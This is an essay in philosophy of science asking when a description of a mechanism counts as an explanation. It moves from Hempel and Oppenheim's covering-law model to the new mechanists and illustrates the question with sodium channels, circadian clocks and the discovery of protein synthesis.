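# What Makes a Description of a Mechanism Explanatory?

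## Mechanisms, and the question of when describing one explains

A mechanistic explanation accounts for something a system does by describing the system's parts, what those parts do, and how their arrangement in space and time lets them do it together. For example, one nerve cell signals to another by releasing molecules of neurotransmitter, which diffuse across a narrow gap and bind to receptors on the second cell, changing the voltage across that cell's membrane. The signalling is the phenomenon, the behaviour or capacity to be explained. The mechanism is the cells, molecules and receptors, organised so that their activities produce the signalling.

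Around the year 2000, a group of philosophers known as the new mechanists built a theory of scientific explanation on this practice. Most had links to Chicago or Pittsburgh, where philosophers of science worked closely with historians, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), they paid unusual attention to how scientists test claims and judge explanations. The same mechanism has many true descriptions, which differ in depth and in the parts they pick out, so the new mechanists need to determine which descriptions explain and what the others lack. This has proved harder than it sounds. The theory they wanted to replace had already failed over a similar question.

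### Explanation as derivation from laws

From the 1940s until the 1970s, the dominant view was that an explanation is a kind of argument. Hempel and Oppenheim's *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) begins with a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury column drops for a moment and then rises. The glass warms and expands first, which leaves more room for the mercury, so the column falls. When the heat reaches the mercury, the mercury expands more than the glass, so the column rises. Some statements in this account report particular conditions, for example, that the tube is glass and holds mercury. Others are general laws about how glass and mercury expand and how poorly glass conducts heat. Together they entail that the column will fall and then rise.

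In symbols, let C₁, …, Cₖ stand for the conditions, L₁, …, Lᵣ for the laws, and E for the sentence that describes the phenomenon. An explanation then has the form

C₁, …, Cₖ, L₁, …, Lᵣ ⊢ E

where the sign ⊢ means that E follows deductively. Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions. E must follow from the premises; the premises must include at least one general law that the derivation really needs; they must be open to test by experiment or observation; and they must be true. Philosophers call this the covering-law model, because a general law covers the case at hand. The model applies to laws as well as to events: Galileo's law of falling bodies follows from Newton's laws together with the mass and radius of the earth. It also makes explanation and prediction the same argument. If E is already known, the argument explains it, and if not, the argument predicts it.

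A biologist might notice that the thermometer story reads like a description of a mechanism, with parts (glass, mercury), something the parts do (expand) and an order in which they do it. On the covering-law model, however, the story is an explanation because it entails the outcome, not because it has these features, and entailment is easy to achieve.

The best-known counterexample comes from the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger. A flagpole of height *h* stands on level ground with the sun at an elevation of θ degrees. Because light travels in straight lines, the shadow's length is *s* = *h* / tan θ, and this derivation seems to explain why the shadow is as long as it is. But we can also rearrange the equation to *h* = *s* tan θ and derive the pole's height from its shadow. If the shadow is 10 metres long and the sun is at 45 degrees, the pole must be 10 metres high. This derivation uses the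 same law, has equally true and testable premises, and meets all four conditions, yet nobody thinks the pole is 10 metres high because of its shadow.

Barometers raise a different problem. Storms tend to follow a sharp fall in the reading, and if we assume for the sake of argument that they always do, the reading entails the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon* entry notes that one can predict the storm from the barometer, but nobody would say that the barometer explains it. A drop in atmospheric pressure causes both the fall in the reading and the storm.

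Requiring explanations to cite causes would not repair the model if causation is understood as Hempel and Oppenheim understood it. They were willing to call their pattern causal explanation, but they meant only that laws connect conditions of one sort with events of another. In this sense, the barometer does cause the storm. A rule about timing would not fix the flagpole case either, because they allowed the conditions to hold at the same time as the phenomenon.

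Other counterexamples concern relevance and redescription. A man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. His case follows from the true generalisation that no man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, but the pills have nothing to do with it. Explaining why opium made a patient sleepy by citing the law that opium makes people sleepy merely redescribes what one wanted to understand, as Hochstein observes in *Mechanistic Mayhem*. The notion of a law also proved hard to define. Salmon, in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, compares the statement that no sphere of gold has a mass above 100,000 kilograms with the same statement about enriched uranium. If both are true, the uranium statement is a matter of law, because a few kilograms are enough for a chain reaction, while the gold statement is true by accident. Hempel and Oppenheim's criteria for lawlike statements (universal form,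 unlimited scope, no mention of particular objects, purely qualitative terms) do not distinguish the two.

### Earlier causes and inner workings

Wesley Salmon, the American philosopher who did most to dismantle the covering-law model, concluded that explanations are not arguments, because an irrelevant premise ruins an explanation but does an argument no harm. In the early 1970s he therefore tried to define explanation in terms of relevance. Within a class A, a factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). Salmon proposed that we explain an event by assembling all the relevant factors and no others. This rules out birth control pills as an explanation of why a man does not become pregnant, since his chance of pregnancy is the same whether or not he takes them. It does not by itself rule out a falling barometer as an explanation of a storm, since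 the fall raises the probability of a storm. By 1978 Salmon no longer believed that a collection of relevant factors was "much of anything in the way of an explanation" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) unless it came with causal accounts of the relevance relations.

The view that replaced it was that explaining an event means placing the event in the causal structure of the world. Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, calls this the ontic conception and contrasts it with Hempel's view that an explanation shows the event was to be expected. The two views differ on improbable events. When an atom decays against the odds, a physicist who knows the statistical laws of decay can say how the event fits into them, despite having had no reason to expect it.

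Salmon's 1984 book added a distinction that the new mechanists built on. As Campaner (2013) summarises it in *Mechanistic and Neo-mechanistic Accounts of Causation*, the etiological aspect of an explanation shows why an event occurred by filling in the causal processes and interactions in its past. The constitutive aspect shows why the event has the character it has by revealing its internal causal mechanisms. For example, how children become able to recall episodes from their lives is an etiological question, and an answer might cite the growth of the hippocampus, a brain structure, and the way parents talk with their children. How a person encodes an episode is a constitutive question, and the answer has to name working parts and what they do.

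The same sentence may therefore explain in answer to one question but not another. "Someone heated it" is a good etiological explanation of why a balloon expanded. The gas law relating temperature to volume describes this expansion but doesn't explain how heating causes it. A constitutive explanation must include the molecules, which move faster when heated and strike the skin of the balloon harder. Salmon worked out the etiological side in detail but left the constitutive side largely undeveloped.

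### Rival definitions of a mechanism

Filling that gap required an account of what a mechanism is. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes ...", where the start is an idealised state and the finish a privileged one. Entities are the things in a mechanism, such as a receptor or a strand of DNA. Activities are what those things do to produce change, and they are named by verbs such as "bind", "unwind", "open" and "repel". Organisation covers the position and orientation of the entities and the order, rate and duration of the activities. Two neurons that lie too far apart cannot signal by diffusion, however well each of them works. If a mechanism is written as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity. Machamer and colleagues hold that these activities are what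 explain the change, so the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can replace an arrow with a verb.

Four years earlier, Stuart Glennan had defined a mechanism as a complex system whose parts produce a behaviour by interacting "according to direct causal laws". Machamer and colleagues objected that the sciences they discussed seldom have such laws. No law, for instance, covers how proteins bind to regions of DNA. They also thought that talk of interactions left out what the parts do to produce the behaviour. In 2002 Glennan replaced laws with "direct, invariant, change-relating generalizations", which state how one part changes when another does and can be stable without being universal.

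In the same year, James Woodward proposed conditions for an acceptable model of a mechanism. The model must describe organised parts and give, for each part, a generalisation that still holds under intervention, meaning a change that someone makes to one part of the system to see what else changes. It must be possible to alter the generalisation for one part without altering the others. The model must also let its user work out how the overall output would vary if the parts or their inputs were different. In 2005, William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen instead defined a mechanism as a structure that performs a function in virtue of its component parts, their operations and their organisation.

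Glennan and others later settled on a "minimal" definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports as broadly adopted. On this definition, a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for it. The definition drops the requirement of regularity, because some mechanisms work only once or irregularly. It also drops the requirement of a function, because some mechanisms serve no purpose; the atmosphere traps heat by a mechanism, but trapping heat is not its purpose. Nor does it include Woodward's requirement that each part can be altered separately, so it allows for systems whose parts are only partly separable. The definition depends heavily on the phrase "responsible for", which can mean that the mechanism produces an end state or that it underlies what the whole system is doing. These two readings correspond roughly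 to Salmon's two aspects.

Some critics object that the minimal definition of a mechanism is so loose that almost anything would qualify. Hochstein thinks this worry is overblown and compares it with statistics. One can build a statistical model of any system in nature, but this does not make statistics empty, since most statistical descriptions of a given system are wrong. Likewise, even if everything turned out to be a mechanism, we would still have to determine which mechanistic description of it was appropriate. The reply is sound, but the looser the definition, the more we need a theory of explanation to separate good descriptions from idle ones.

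### What the definition excludes

Even the minimal definition excludes correlations, though a mechanism may lie behind one. A barometer's fall and a storm go together, but neither produces the other. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that blood flow in the brain increases while people perform cognitive tasks, but that this alone does not show that the change in blood flow explains the performance. The definition also excludes mere sequences. Wednesday always follows Tuesday, but Tuesday does not bring Wednesday about. Static arrangements of parts are excluded too, because something like a finished jigsaw puzzle has spatial order but no activity.

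Mechanisms also differ, less obviously, from aggregates. The mass of a sandpile is the sum of the masses of its grains, however they are arranged. A clock's parts, by contrast, are not interchangeable, and it keeps time only if they fit together in the right places and move in the right order. Describing a mechanism therefore requires more than saying that something has parts, even if their properties add up to those of the whole.

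### From description to explanation

These exclusions settle at least what a mechanism is not. Hochstein argues that many disputes in the field come from confusing what a mechanism is with what represents it and with when someone has used it to explain something. A mechanism exists in the world. Ion channels in nerve cells opened and closed long before anyone studied them, and their doing so is neither correct nor incorrect. A mechanistic model is a text, a diagram or a set of equations, and it can be accurate or inaccurate. Hochstein calls an answer to a why-question an explanation if it refers to a mechanism and is scientifically appropriate.

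Carl Craver, one of the three philosophers behind the 2000 definition, has written as though mechanisms themselves explain things. On this way of talking, a cut brake line and a drunk driver explain the crash whether or not anybody mentions them. Bechtel replied that "mechanisms do not explain themselves". Hochstein takes the disagreement to be mostly about words, since Craver also distinguishes ontic, textual and communicative modes of explanation, which correspond to mechanism, representation and answer. That seems right, but Craver's main claim still holds in these terms: an explanatory text is good partly because it represents the mechanism correctly. This leaves open what else the text needs.

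Hochstein's distinction also affects how to judge a single model. Different models of the same mechanism idealise it in different ways, and answering one why-question may take several of them. So a model that represents more of the mechanism is not automatically a better explanation, even if a scientific community that knows more about the mechanism can explain more.

Against this background, a claim by Machamer and colleagues looks bolder than it did in 2000. They write that to describe the mechanism for a phenomenon "is to explain that phenomenon, i.e., to explain how it was produced", which moves directly from representation to explanation. They do add that a complete description runs from beginning to end without gaps, and goes down only as far as the entities and activities that a given field treats as unproblematic. But they also allow that a wrong description can still make a phenomenon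 intelligible, whereas Hempel and Oppenheim had required an explanation's premises to be true.

Later mechanists ask for more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Craver co-wrote, lists norms for constitutive explanations, which should go beyond redescribing the phenomenon, include only relevant factors, be correct, be complete enough for the purpose, and be intelligible to people with the right background. The explanation that cited birth control pills violated the relevance norm. That norm is also the hardest to apply, because countless things are true of every working part of a cell or a brain. Only particular cases can show whether the mechanists' theory supplies a way to apply it. Those cases can come from biology, where researchers have had to infer many of the parts, or from artificial neural networks, where researchers can inspect every part. If L. R. Franklin-Hall,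 the theory's chief critic, is right that it does not separate descriptions that explain from true ones that do not, then the new mechanists have repeated the fault that defeated the covering-law model.

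## How a sodium channel opens: the standard account applied

Machamer and colleagues apply their definition most fully to the depolarisation of an axon terminal, the far end of the fibre that carries a nerve cell's signals. Depolarisation is a positive change in the voltage across the cell's membrane. It is the first stage of chemical signalling between nerve cells, because a terminal releases neurotransmitter only after its voltage changes. Machamer and colleagues based their picture of the channel on the verbal account in a 1992 textbook and idealised it, so the example is a better guide to their view of what a mechanistic description should contain than to the current state of channel research.

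### From the resting state to depolarisation

At rest, the inside of a nerve cell is roughly 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. Sodium ions, which carry a positive charge, are more concentrated outside. Both differences favour sodium moving into the cell, but the ions can cross the membrane only through channels, and the channels discussed here are shut at rest.

Each channel is a protein, and two of its parts matter most to how it works. One is an alpha helix, a corkscrew-shaped stretch with positively charged amino acids at even intervals, which serves as the voltage gate. The other is a hairpin turn with its own arrangement of charges, which will line the pore once the channel opens. The set-up conditions include these structures, their position and orientation in the membrane, the sodium concentrations inside and outside the axon, and a depolarisation already spreading down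 the axon. They also include temperature, acidity, and the presence or absence of drugs that act on the channel, though textbooks often leave such conditions unstated.

Four activities lead from the set-up to the end:

1. The spreading depolarisation repels the positive charges in the helix.
2. The helix rotates about its central axis, which opens a pore through the membrane.
3. The protein bends, and this moves the hairpins from the outer side of the membrane into the pore. Their charges make the pore selective for sodium.
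4. Sodium ions move through the pore into the cell by diffusion and electrical attraction.

The termination condition is a higher sodium concentration inside the terminal and a correspondingly higher membrane voltage, which peaks at roughly +50 millivolts. The division into steps is a convenience, since in the cell the repulsion grows as the depolarisation spreads, and the helix turns as the repulsion grows.

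Machamer, Darden and Craver reject the words "input" and "output", which an engineer might use for the arriving voltage change and the sodium inside the terminal. An input enters a system from outside, but most of the set-up is already in place, including the shape of the helix and the spacing of its charges. Nobody could predict the effect of a voltage change without knowing about these. "Output" is misleading because nothing comes out, and the sodium ends up inside the cell, along the inner surface of the membrane. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the features to be explained may be neither inputs nor outputs, because they may concern how a process unfolds over time.

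"Depolarise the axon, and sodium accumulates in the terminal" is a true statement about inputs and outputs, and it supports predictions. But it explains little, because it is roughly what we wanted to explain.

### Activities as causes

The four steps are meant to explain the depolarisation because they have productive continuity, meaning that each step brings about the next without a gap. Omitting a step leaves a gap in the explanation. Without the third step, the description still explains why the pore opens, but not why sodium passes through it and other ions do not. Without the first, it doesn't explain why the helix turns.

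According to Machamer, Darden and Craver, activities fill the gaps, and activities are types of causes. They follow the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who observed that "cause" is a very general word and becomes meaningful only when more specific verbs fill it out, such as "scrape", "push", "burn" and "knock over". On this view, a sodium channel is a cause only in a derivative sense. The real causes are its turning, bending and opening, just as pneumonia clears up because of what penicillin does. Entities are equally necessary, since repulsion needs something with a charge. A covering-law theorist would look for a law that connects depolarisation with the entry of sodium, but Machamer and colleagues hold that it is "not the regularities that explain but the activities that sustain the regularities".

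Some mechanists have not accepted activities as a separate kind of thing. In Glennan's 2002 account, an interaction is just a change in one part that brings about a change in another. For instance, the helix changes its angle, and this changes the pore from closed to open. James Tabery replied that this account leaves the "bringing about" unexplained, and that only an activity can explain it. Kaiser, in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, finds talk of activities easier to follow and closer to the way scientists explain things, since they say that a neurotransmitter binds to a receptor, not that it changes from unbound to bound. But scientists' usage alone doesn't settle the question because, as Kaiser also points out, someone with Glennan's earlier view could read the same scientific practice as the study of objects and their changing properties.

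Ion channels also fit the doctrine less neatly than the list of verbs suggests. During an action potential, the brief voltage spike that travels along an axon, some channels have to stay open for a while. Kaiser concludes that a mechanism may depend on properties that stay the same, so not everything that matters in it produces change. The entry of sodium is also an awkward fit, because the turning helix only removes an obstacle, and existing differences in concentration and charge then drive the sodium in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists cases like this, where a mechanism works by inhibiting an inhibitor, as a problem for theories that require a cause to transmit some physical quantity to its effect. Machamer, Darden and Craver can accommodate these cases, because opening counts as an activity, but then some of their arrows stand for permitting a change and others for producing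 one. This lends some support to critics who complain that the notion of an activity lacks an analysis.

### Where the description stops

Machamer and colleagues do not think a neurobiologist needs to ask what holds the helix together or why like charges repel, though physicists could say a good deal about both. A description may stop, or "bottom out", at whatever the field treats as unproblematic. In molecular biology and molecular neurobiology, the entities at this bottom level are large molecules, smaller molecules and ions. The activities fall into four kinds, and the sodium channel example contains all of them.

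| Kind of activity | Examples | In the axon terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Geometrico-mechanical | fitting, turning, opening, colliding, bending | the helix rotates, the protein bends and the pore opens |
| Electro-chemical | attracting, repelling, bonding, breaking | the depolarisation repels the helix, and the cell's interior attracts sodium |
| Energetic | diffusing | sodium moves from a higher concentration to a lower one |
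| Electro-magnetic | conducting electrical impulses | the depolarisation spreads along the axon |

Where a description bottoms out depends partly on training and interest. A neurobiologist who studies the behaviour of whole animals stops well above the level of ions. Biologists in 1999 seldom described chemical bonds at the quantum level, although a future problem might require it. Darden (2008), in *Mechanisms and Models*, accepts that some stopping points are more or less arbitrary but justifies others on the grounds that anything much smaller than a molecule lacks the size, shape and charge to play a part in a molecular mechanism. This fits the sodium channel well, because the helix turns because of charges spaced along its whole length, an arrangement no single electron has.

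Machamer and colleagues give a mostly historical answer to the question of why activities of these four kinds make anything intelligible. In the seventeenth century, natural philosophers explained things by shapes, motions and simple machines. Chemists and electricians of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries added new activities, and the concepts of energy and electromagnetism added more. A follower of the early mechanical philosophy would probably have accepted the turning helix but balked at the repulsion that turns it. Machamer and colleagues write that there is "no logical story" about how the four kinds came to be privileged, and that intelligibility is "historically constituted and disciplinarily relative". They also conjecture, without arguing for it, that our understanding of activities begins with the senses. People see things collide and feel themselves push, pull and rotate,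 and they extend these experiences to molecules.

If intelligibility depends on what a field finds unproblematic, two fields can disagree about whether a description makes the opening of a channel intelligible, and no fact about the channel will settle the disagreement. Hempel and Oppenheim's account did not have this problem, because whether an argument met their conditions did not depend on who was reading it. Intelligibility therefore cannot be all there is to explanation. The three philosophers implied as much when they allowed that a description can be intelligible but wrong. One of their examples is the idea that nerves conduct signals by vibrating internally.

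### Who chooses the start and the finish

The start and end of the description raise a similar worry. Machamer and colleagues grant that set-up conditions may result from earlier processes, which scientists idealise into a static slice of time. The resting state of a nerve cell is an example, since the cell keeps its sodium low only by continually pumping it out. The depolarisation that arrives along the axon likewise comes from other sodium channels further up, which opened a moment earlier for the same reason.

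The mechanism ends in a "privileged" state, such as rest, equilibrium or the production of something. A state may be privileged because investigators set out to understand or create it, or because it is the last stage of what they identify as a single, integral process. Both reasons depend on the investigators, although the second sounds more like a fact about the cell. For the axon terminal, Machamer, Darden and Craver choose the rise in sodium and voltage because it ends "what is taken to be a unitary process", namely the depolarisation. But the next event is an inflow of calcium, so a researcher who studies neurotransmitter release would treat the same state as a middle stage. It isn't a state of rest or equilibrium either, because the voltage soon falls again.

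Darden later conceded much of this, writing that the beginnings and ends of mechanisms are "more or less arbitrarily chosen". Some choices seem natural, such as starting DNA replication with one double helix and ending it with two. But in a continuing series of mechanisms, particularly a cyclic one, investigators may choose the start and stop points only for convenience.

### Mechanisms that never finish

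Cycles are common in biology, but Bechtel argues in *Biological Mechanisms* that people tend to imagine a mechanism as a line, with each part passing its product to the next, and that defining mechanisms by their start and finish reinforces this habit. Biochemists draw fermentation as a line from glucose to alcohol, with reactions involving a helper molecule called NAD⁺ off to one side. Yet these side reactions connect the main line into a loop, because a late step restores the NAD⁺ that an earlier step used. Biochemists also struggled for years to describe the Krebs cycle, a central part of how cells extract energy from food, as a sequence. Bechtel and Abrahamsen report in *Thinking Dynamically About Biological Mechanisms* that the crucial innovation was to close the sequence into a loop.

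Neither case refutes the original definition, which allows forks, joins and cycles between the start and the finish. Fermentation still begins with glucose and ends with alcohol. Standing regulation is harder to fit into the definition. James Watt's governor, introduced in 1788, links a steam engine's flywheel to its steam valve so that the supply falls when the wheel turns too fast and rises when it turns too slowly. The governor works for as long as the engine runs, and no stage counts as the end. The processes that hold body temperature steady are similar. Bechtel and Abrahamsen think that such continuous activity is normal for living things, since an organism that stopped working would drift into thermodynamic equilibrium with its surroundings and die. In their view, biological mechanisms generally run by default and do not need something to start them.

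Their main example is the circadian clock, which produces a rhythm of about 24 hours and keeps it, with only a small error, without light or other cues to the time of day. In fruit flies, cells copy the gene *period* into messenger RNA and use the RNA to make a protein, which enters the nucleus and inhibits further copying of the gene. Hardin, Hall and Rosbash found in 1990 that the amounts of RNA and protein both rise and fall daily, with the protein about eight hours behind. Any point in this loop could serve as the set-up condition.

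The clock also tells against the idea that continuity is enough. In 1965 Brian Goodwin had published a model of a similar loop, in which messenger RNA (X) leads to an enzyme (Y), the enzyme to a repressor (Z), and the repressor slows the production of RNA:

dX/dt = k₁ / (Zⁿ + 1) − k₄X

dY/dt = k₂X − k₅Y

dZ/dt = k₃Y − k₆Z

Each *k* is the rate of one operation. The subtracted terms describe how the molecules break down, and *n* is the number of repressor molecules that must interact to inhibit the gene. Goodwin's simulations suggested that the loop would oscillate indefinitely with *n* at 2 or 3. In 1968 Griffith found that it did so only with *n* above 9, which biologists considered unrealistic. With a lower *n* in the original equations, the concentrations settle down and the rhythm dies out, although other changes to the equations, for example to the breakdown terms, can produce oscillation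 at realistic values. A verbal description of the loop includes the same operations in either case, so it fits a system that oscillates as well as one that doesn't. Bechtel and Abrahamsen conclude that explaining such a rhythm requires combining the description of parts and operations with a computational model of how they behave over time.

One could reply that every loop is a sequence if we follow it through time. Craver, Glennan and Povich take this view in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, and note that the same part can appear repeatedly at different stages, as the lungs do in breathing. The protein that inhibits the gene tonight comes after the RNA that gave rise to it, so nothing has to cause its own past. This reply preserves productive continuity, but it does less to preserve a start and finish, because we still have to choose where the sequence begins and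 ends, and for the clock any hour would serve equally well. The sequence also explains today's peak by yesterday's, whereas the phenomenon to be explained is that the peaks recur.

Craver and colleagues also draw a mechanism as a process between an input and an output. They call the input and output "phenomenon-defining endpoints" and place them outside the process. In their example, someone touches a roundworm on the head and the worm backs away. Craver had refused to use the words "input" and "output" in 2000, but he and his colleagues use both here. The words suit the worm, which has a clear stimulus and response, better than they suit a sodium channel or a clock.

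### Does the phenomenon fix the boundaries?

Most mechanists now rely on a more general answer, that the phenomenon determines where its mechanism begins and ends. The minimal definition doesn't mention a start or finish, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that mechanisms are often not linear. If the phenomenon is a steady body temperature, the mechanism is whatever continuously keeps the temperature within its limits. If it is the depolarisation of an axon terminal, the mechanism runs from the arriving voltage change to the sodium inside the terminal. The release of neurotransmitter is a different phenomenon, so its mechanism has different boundaries.

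This answer may make boundaries look like a product of scientists' interests. Bechtel accepted that conclusion in 2015, arguing that scientists impose both a mechanism's boundaries and the time scale on which they describe it. Kaiser thinks the conclusion does not follow. Scientists choose which phenomenon to study, but once they have specified it well enough, what belongs to the mechanism can still be a matter of fact. Kaiser seems right that choosing a question does not make the answer a matter of choice. But scientists often cannot specify a phenomenon well until they know something about its mechanism. Bechtel's example is metabolism, which researchers first thought was a way of generating heat. They did not recognise that it converts the energy in food into a chemical form that other processes can use until after Karl Lohmann discovered the molecule ATP in 1929. Findings about the mechanism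 therefore changed how researchers specified the phenomenon, which was meant to determine the mechanism's boundaries.

Even when a phenomenon is well specified, part of its mechanism's boundary remains open. Suppose everyone agrees on when the depolarisation of the terminal starts and stops. The depolarisation depends on the helix and the sodium, but also on the temperature, the pump that keeps sodium low inside the cell, and the blood supply that keeps the cell alive. The cell membrane cannot be the boundary, because the sodium starts outside the cell, and Kaiser notes that mechanisms frequently cross natural boundaries like this one. Mechanists answer that a mechanism contains only what is relevant to its phenomenon. Applying that answer requires a test of relevance, but the 2000 account of the channel does not give one, and it lists temperature among the set-up conditions along with the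 helix.

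## How cells make proteins: intelligible descriptions that were wrong

Machamer and colleagues' other extended example is protein synthesis, which took biologists most of the 1950s and some of the 1960s to work out. One early description of the mechanism was broadly right but omitted a crucial step. Another covered the whole process without an obvious gap but was false. The case therefore tests whether a description must be true to explain anything.

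### The problem of order

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in about twenty kinds. Crick's 1958 paper *On Protein Synthesis* describes a typical protein as a chain of about 230 amino acids. A chain that long has 20²³⁰, or about 10²⁹⁹, possible sequences, yet cells reliably make the right one. Small differences can matter greatly. Vernon Ingram had recently shown that the haemoglobin of people with sickle-cell anaemia has valine in place of glutamic acid, apparently at just one position out of about 300.

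Crick divided the problem into flows of energy, matter and information. By information he meant the specification of the amino acid sequence, which he considered the crux. The chemical step that joins two amino acids is the same whichever two they are, so it cannot determine their order. Enzymes, the proteins that drive most reactions in cells, are unlikely to determine it either. Crick quotes the biochemist A. L. Dounce, who realized why when an examiner asked him how cells might make proteins. If enzymes ordered the amino acids, other enzymes would have to order the amino acids in those enzymes, and so on without end. Dounce became convinced that cells must use a template.

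### Two descriptions of the mechanism

In 1953 Paul Zamecnik, a biochemist at Massachusetts General Hospital, drew a diagram of the path from free amino acids to protein. In it, ATP supplies the energy to activate the amino acids, and the cell then joins them at the microsomes, which later turned out to be ribosomes attached to other cell material. These steps were correct, but as Machamer and colleagues point out, none of them puts the amino acids in order. The diagram shows no nucleic acids, although biochemists already knew that microsomes contain RNA. Zamecnik recalled in 1999 that his group had known since 1944 that DNA must have some role, so they left nucleic acids out because they could not yet describe what they did. The diagram helps to explain where the energy for the chemical bonds comes from, but not why a cell makes insulin rather than a scrambled chain of the same amino acids.

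The physicist George Gamow suggested in *Possible relation between deoxyribonucleic acid and protein structures* (1954) that the double helix of DNA is a template with holes that amino acids fit into. As Nirenberg describes the idea in a Nobel lecture, each hole lies between a pair of bases and the neighbouring bases on the two strands, so the order of the bases determines the order of the holes.

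James Watson, who had discovered the double helix with Crick the year before, knew of evidence that proteins form in association with RNA and not directly on DNA, so he proposed that the holes were in RNA. In his version, the bases of the RNA determine the shapes of the holes, each amino acid falls into a hole that fits it, and neighbouring amino acids then bond to form the protein. Every arrow in this description has a verb for an activity that biologists already accepted, either fitting or bonding.

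The idea also suited the scientific views of the time. According to Watson (1962), in *The involvement of RNA in the synthesis of proteins*, some physicists had suggested that undiscovered long-range forces were at work when genes replicate. The chemist Linus Pauling disliked this suggestion and insisted on known, short-range forces between complementary surfaces. The structure of DNA seemed to support his view, and the idea of a hole that fits an amino acid also relied on complementary surfaces.

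### Why the holes were wrong

The difficulties began in the autumn of 1954, when Watson and Leslie Orgel tried to construct RNA structures with suitable holes. Plausible arrangements of the RNA backbone didn't produce good ones. Even when they ignored the backbone, they couldn't find holes that would distinguish valine from isoleucine, whose side groups differ by only one carbon atom and two hydrogens. The description named the activity that its most important arrow stood for, but nobody could show that RNA was capable of it.

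The next evidence came from ribosomes, which contain most of a cell's RNA. Watson and his colleagues had assumed that this ribosomal RNA was the template. In 1958 Belozersky and Spirin reported that species with very different proportions of bases in their DNA have very similar proportions in their ribosomal RNA. If holes in ribosomal RNA ordered the amino acids, species with different proteins should have had different ribosomal RNA. Machamer and colleagues present this as the evidence that disproved the idea of the holes. But it counts only against ribosomal RNA as the template, and some other RNA could still have had the holes. The idea also failed because nobody could construct convincing holes and because cells turned out to order amino acids in another way.

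Crick had suggested this other way in early 1955. He proposed that each amino acid first attaches to an adaptor molecule, which forms hydrogen bonds with the bases of the RNA template, so the amino acid itself does not combine with the template. Hydrogen bonds are weak attractions, like those that hold the two strands of DNA together. Crick was reasoning from an activity to an entity. The bases were well suited to hydrogen bonding but badly suited to binding amino acids, so he inferred that something had to connect the two. Darden and Craver, in *Strategies in the interfield discovery of the mechanism of protein synthesis*, identify this use of knowledge about types of entities and activities as one of two general strategies for closing gaps in a mechanism. The other is to fill in the roles in an overall framework.

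In 1956 Mahlon Hoagland, working in Zamecnik's laboratory, found that activated amino acids attach to small RNA molecules, now called transfer RNA. Watson recalls that almost nobody had anticipated this. Further experiments, particularly by Hoagland and Paul Berg, showed that each of these molecules carries a specific amino acid, as Crick's adaptors would have to.

In 1959 Davern and Meselson grew bacteria first with heavy isotopes of carbon and nitrogen and then with ordinary ones, and found that the heavy ribosomal RNA stayed intact for at least two generations. If ribosomal RNA were the template for proteins, templates should therefore last. Yet experiments at the Institut Pasteur suggested that at least some templates survive for only a few per cent of a generation. Watson thought none of these experiments was convincing by itself but that together they made a strong case. Tissières and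 Schlessinger also found that an enzyme that destroys DNA cut protein synthesis in bacterial extracts to 20–40% of its usual level, as expected if the extracts had to keep making new templates from DNA.

The template turned out to be messenger RNA, a linear copy of the DNA. Transfer RNAs bring amino acids to the ribosome, where the bases of the transfer RNAs form hydrogen bonds with complementary bases in the messenger. The ribosome holds the RNAs in position while the amino acids bond in the right order, but it does not determine that order. This account keeps Zamecnik's source of energy and site of synthesis, along with Watson's idea that the order of bases in RNA fixes the order of amino acids. It differs from the account based on holes mainly in the activity that orders the amino acids, which is hydrogen bonding between bases.

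### Sketches and schemata

Machamer and colleagues call Zamecnik's diagram a mechanism sketch, an abstract description with gaps that nobody can yet fill. A mechanism schema is also abstract, but its details are known and scientists can supply them when they need to. Their example is the central dogma of molecular biology, which Watson drew in a 1965 textbook:

DNA → RNA → protein

Watson labelled the first arrow "transcription" and the second "translation". By then, biologists could expand each word into a series of steps. The same diagram drawn in 1954 would have been a sketch, because nobody knew what steps the second arrow stood for, and "translation" would have been a name for the gap. Whether a description is a sketch or a schema therefore depends on what scientists know as well as on what it contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the distinction may be too sharp,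 because completeness is a matter of degree.

Once biologists can fill in a schema, they can use it to predict and explain particular cases. From the order of bases in a gene, they can predict the order of amino acids in the protein and how the protein would differ if one base were changed.

Leaving out detail does not by itself make a schema apply more widely. Machamer and colleagues distinguish abstraction, which concerns how much detail a description omits, from generality, which concerns how many cases it covers. The central dogma holds for most protein synthesis in most species. Some RNA viruses use a shorter path, RNA → protein. Retroviruses first copy their RNA into DNA, so their schema is

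RNA → DNA → RNA → protein

This description is as abstract as the central dogma but covers far fewer cases. Conversely, a detailed description can be very general. For example, Crick noted that cells join amino acids in the same way in practically every protein, by forming a particular chemical link and eliminating water.

On the covering-law model, retroviruses look like an exception to the central dogma that requires a more careful law. For a mechanist, they have a different mechanism. The retroviral schema has a narrower scope than the central dogma, but it explains how retroviruses make proteins just as well as the central dogma explains how we do.

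### How-possibly and how-actually

Unlike Zamecnik's diagram, which was incomplete, Watson's description of holes was false. A how-possibly description describes how something could produce a phenomenon, whether or not it does, and a how-actually description describes how it really does so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a how-possibly model as a hypothesis, which is also a how-actually model if it is true, even if nobody knows this yet. In early 1955, Watson's holes and Crick's adaptors were both hypotheses of this kind. Crick's was also a how-actually description because cells do use adaptors, not because of its form or how well biologists understood it.

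A description can also be both incomplete and conjectural. Stegmann (2016) concludes in *‘Genetic Coding’ Reconsidered* that scientists in the 1950s used the word "code" to refer to mechanism sketches, which provided how-possibly explanations of the way nucleic acids order amino acids.

Watson and Orgel's failure shows that even "how possibly" can be too generous a label for a description. Saying that RNA could use holes to order amino acids is a claim about what RNA can do, and that claim may also be false. The holes seemed possible until someone considered what shape they would need to be.

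### Whether a false description can explain

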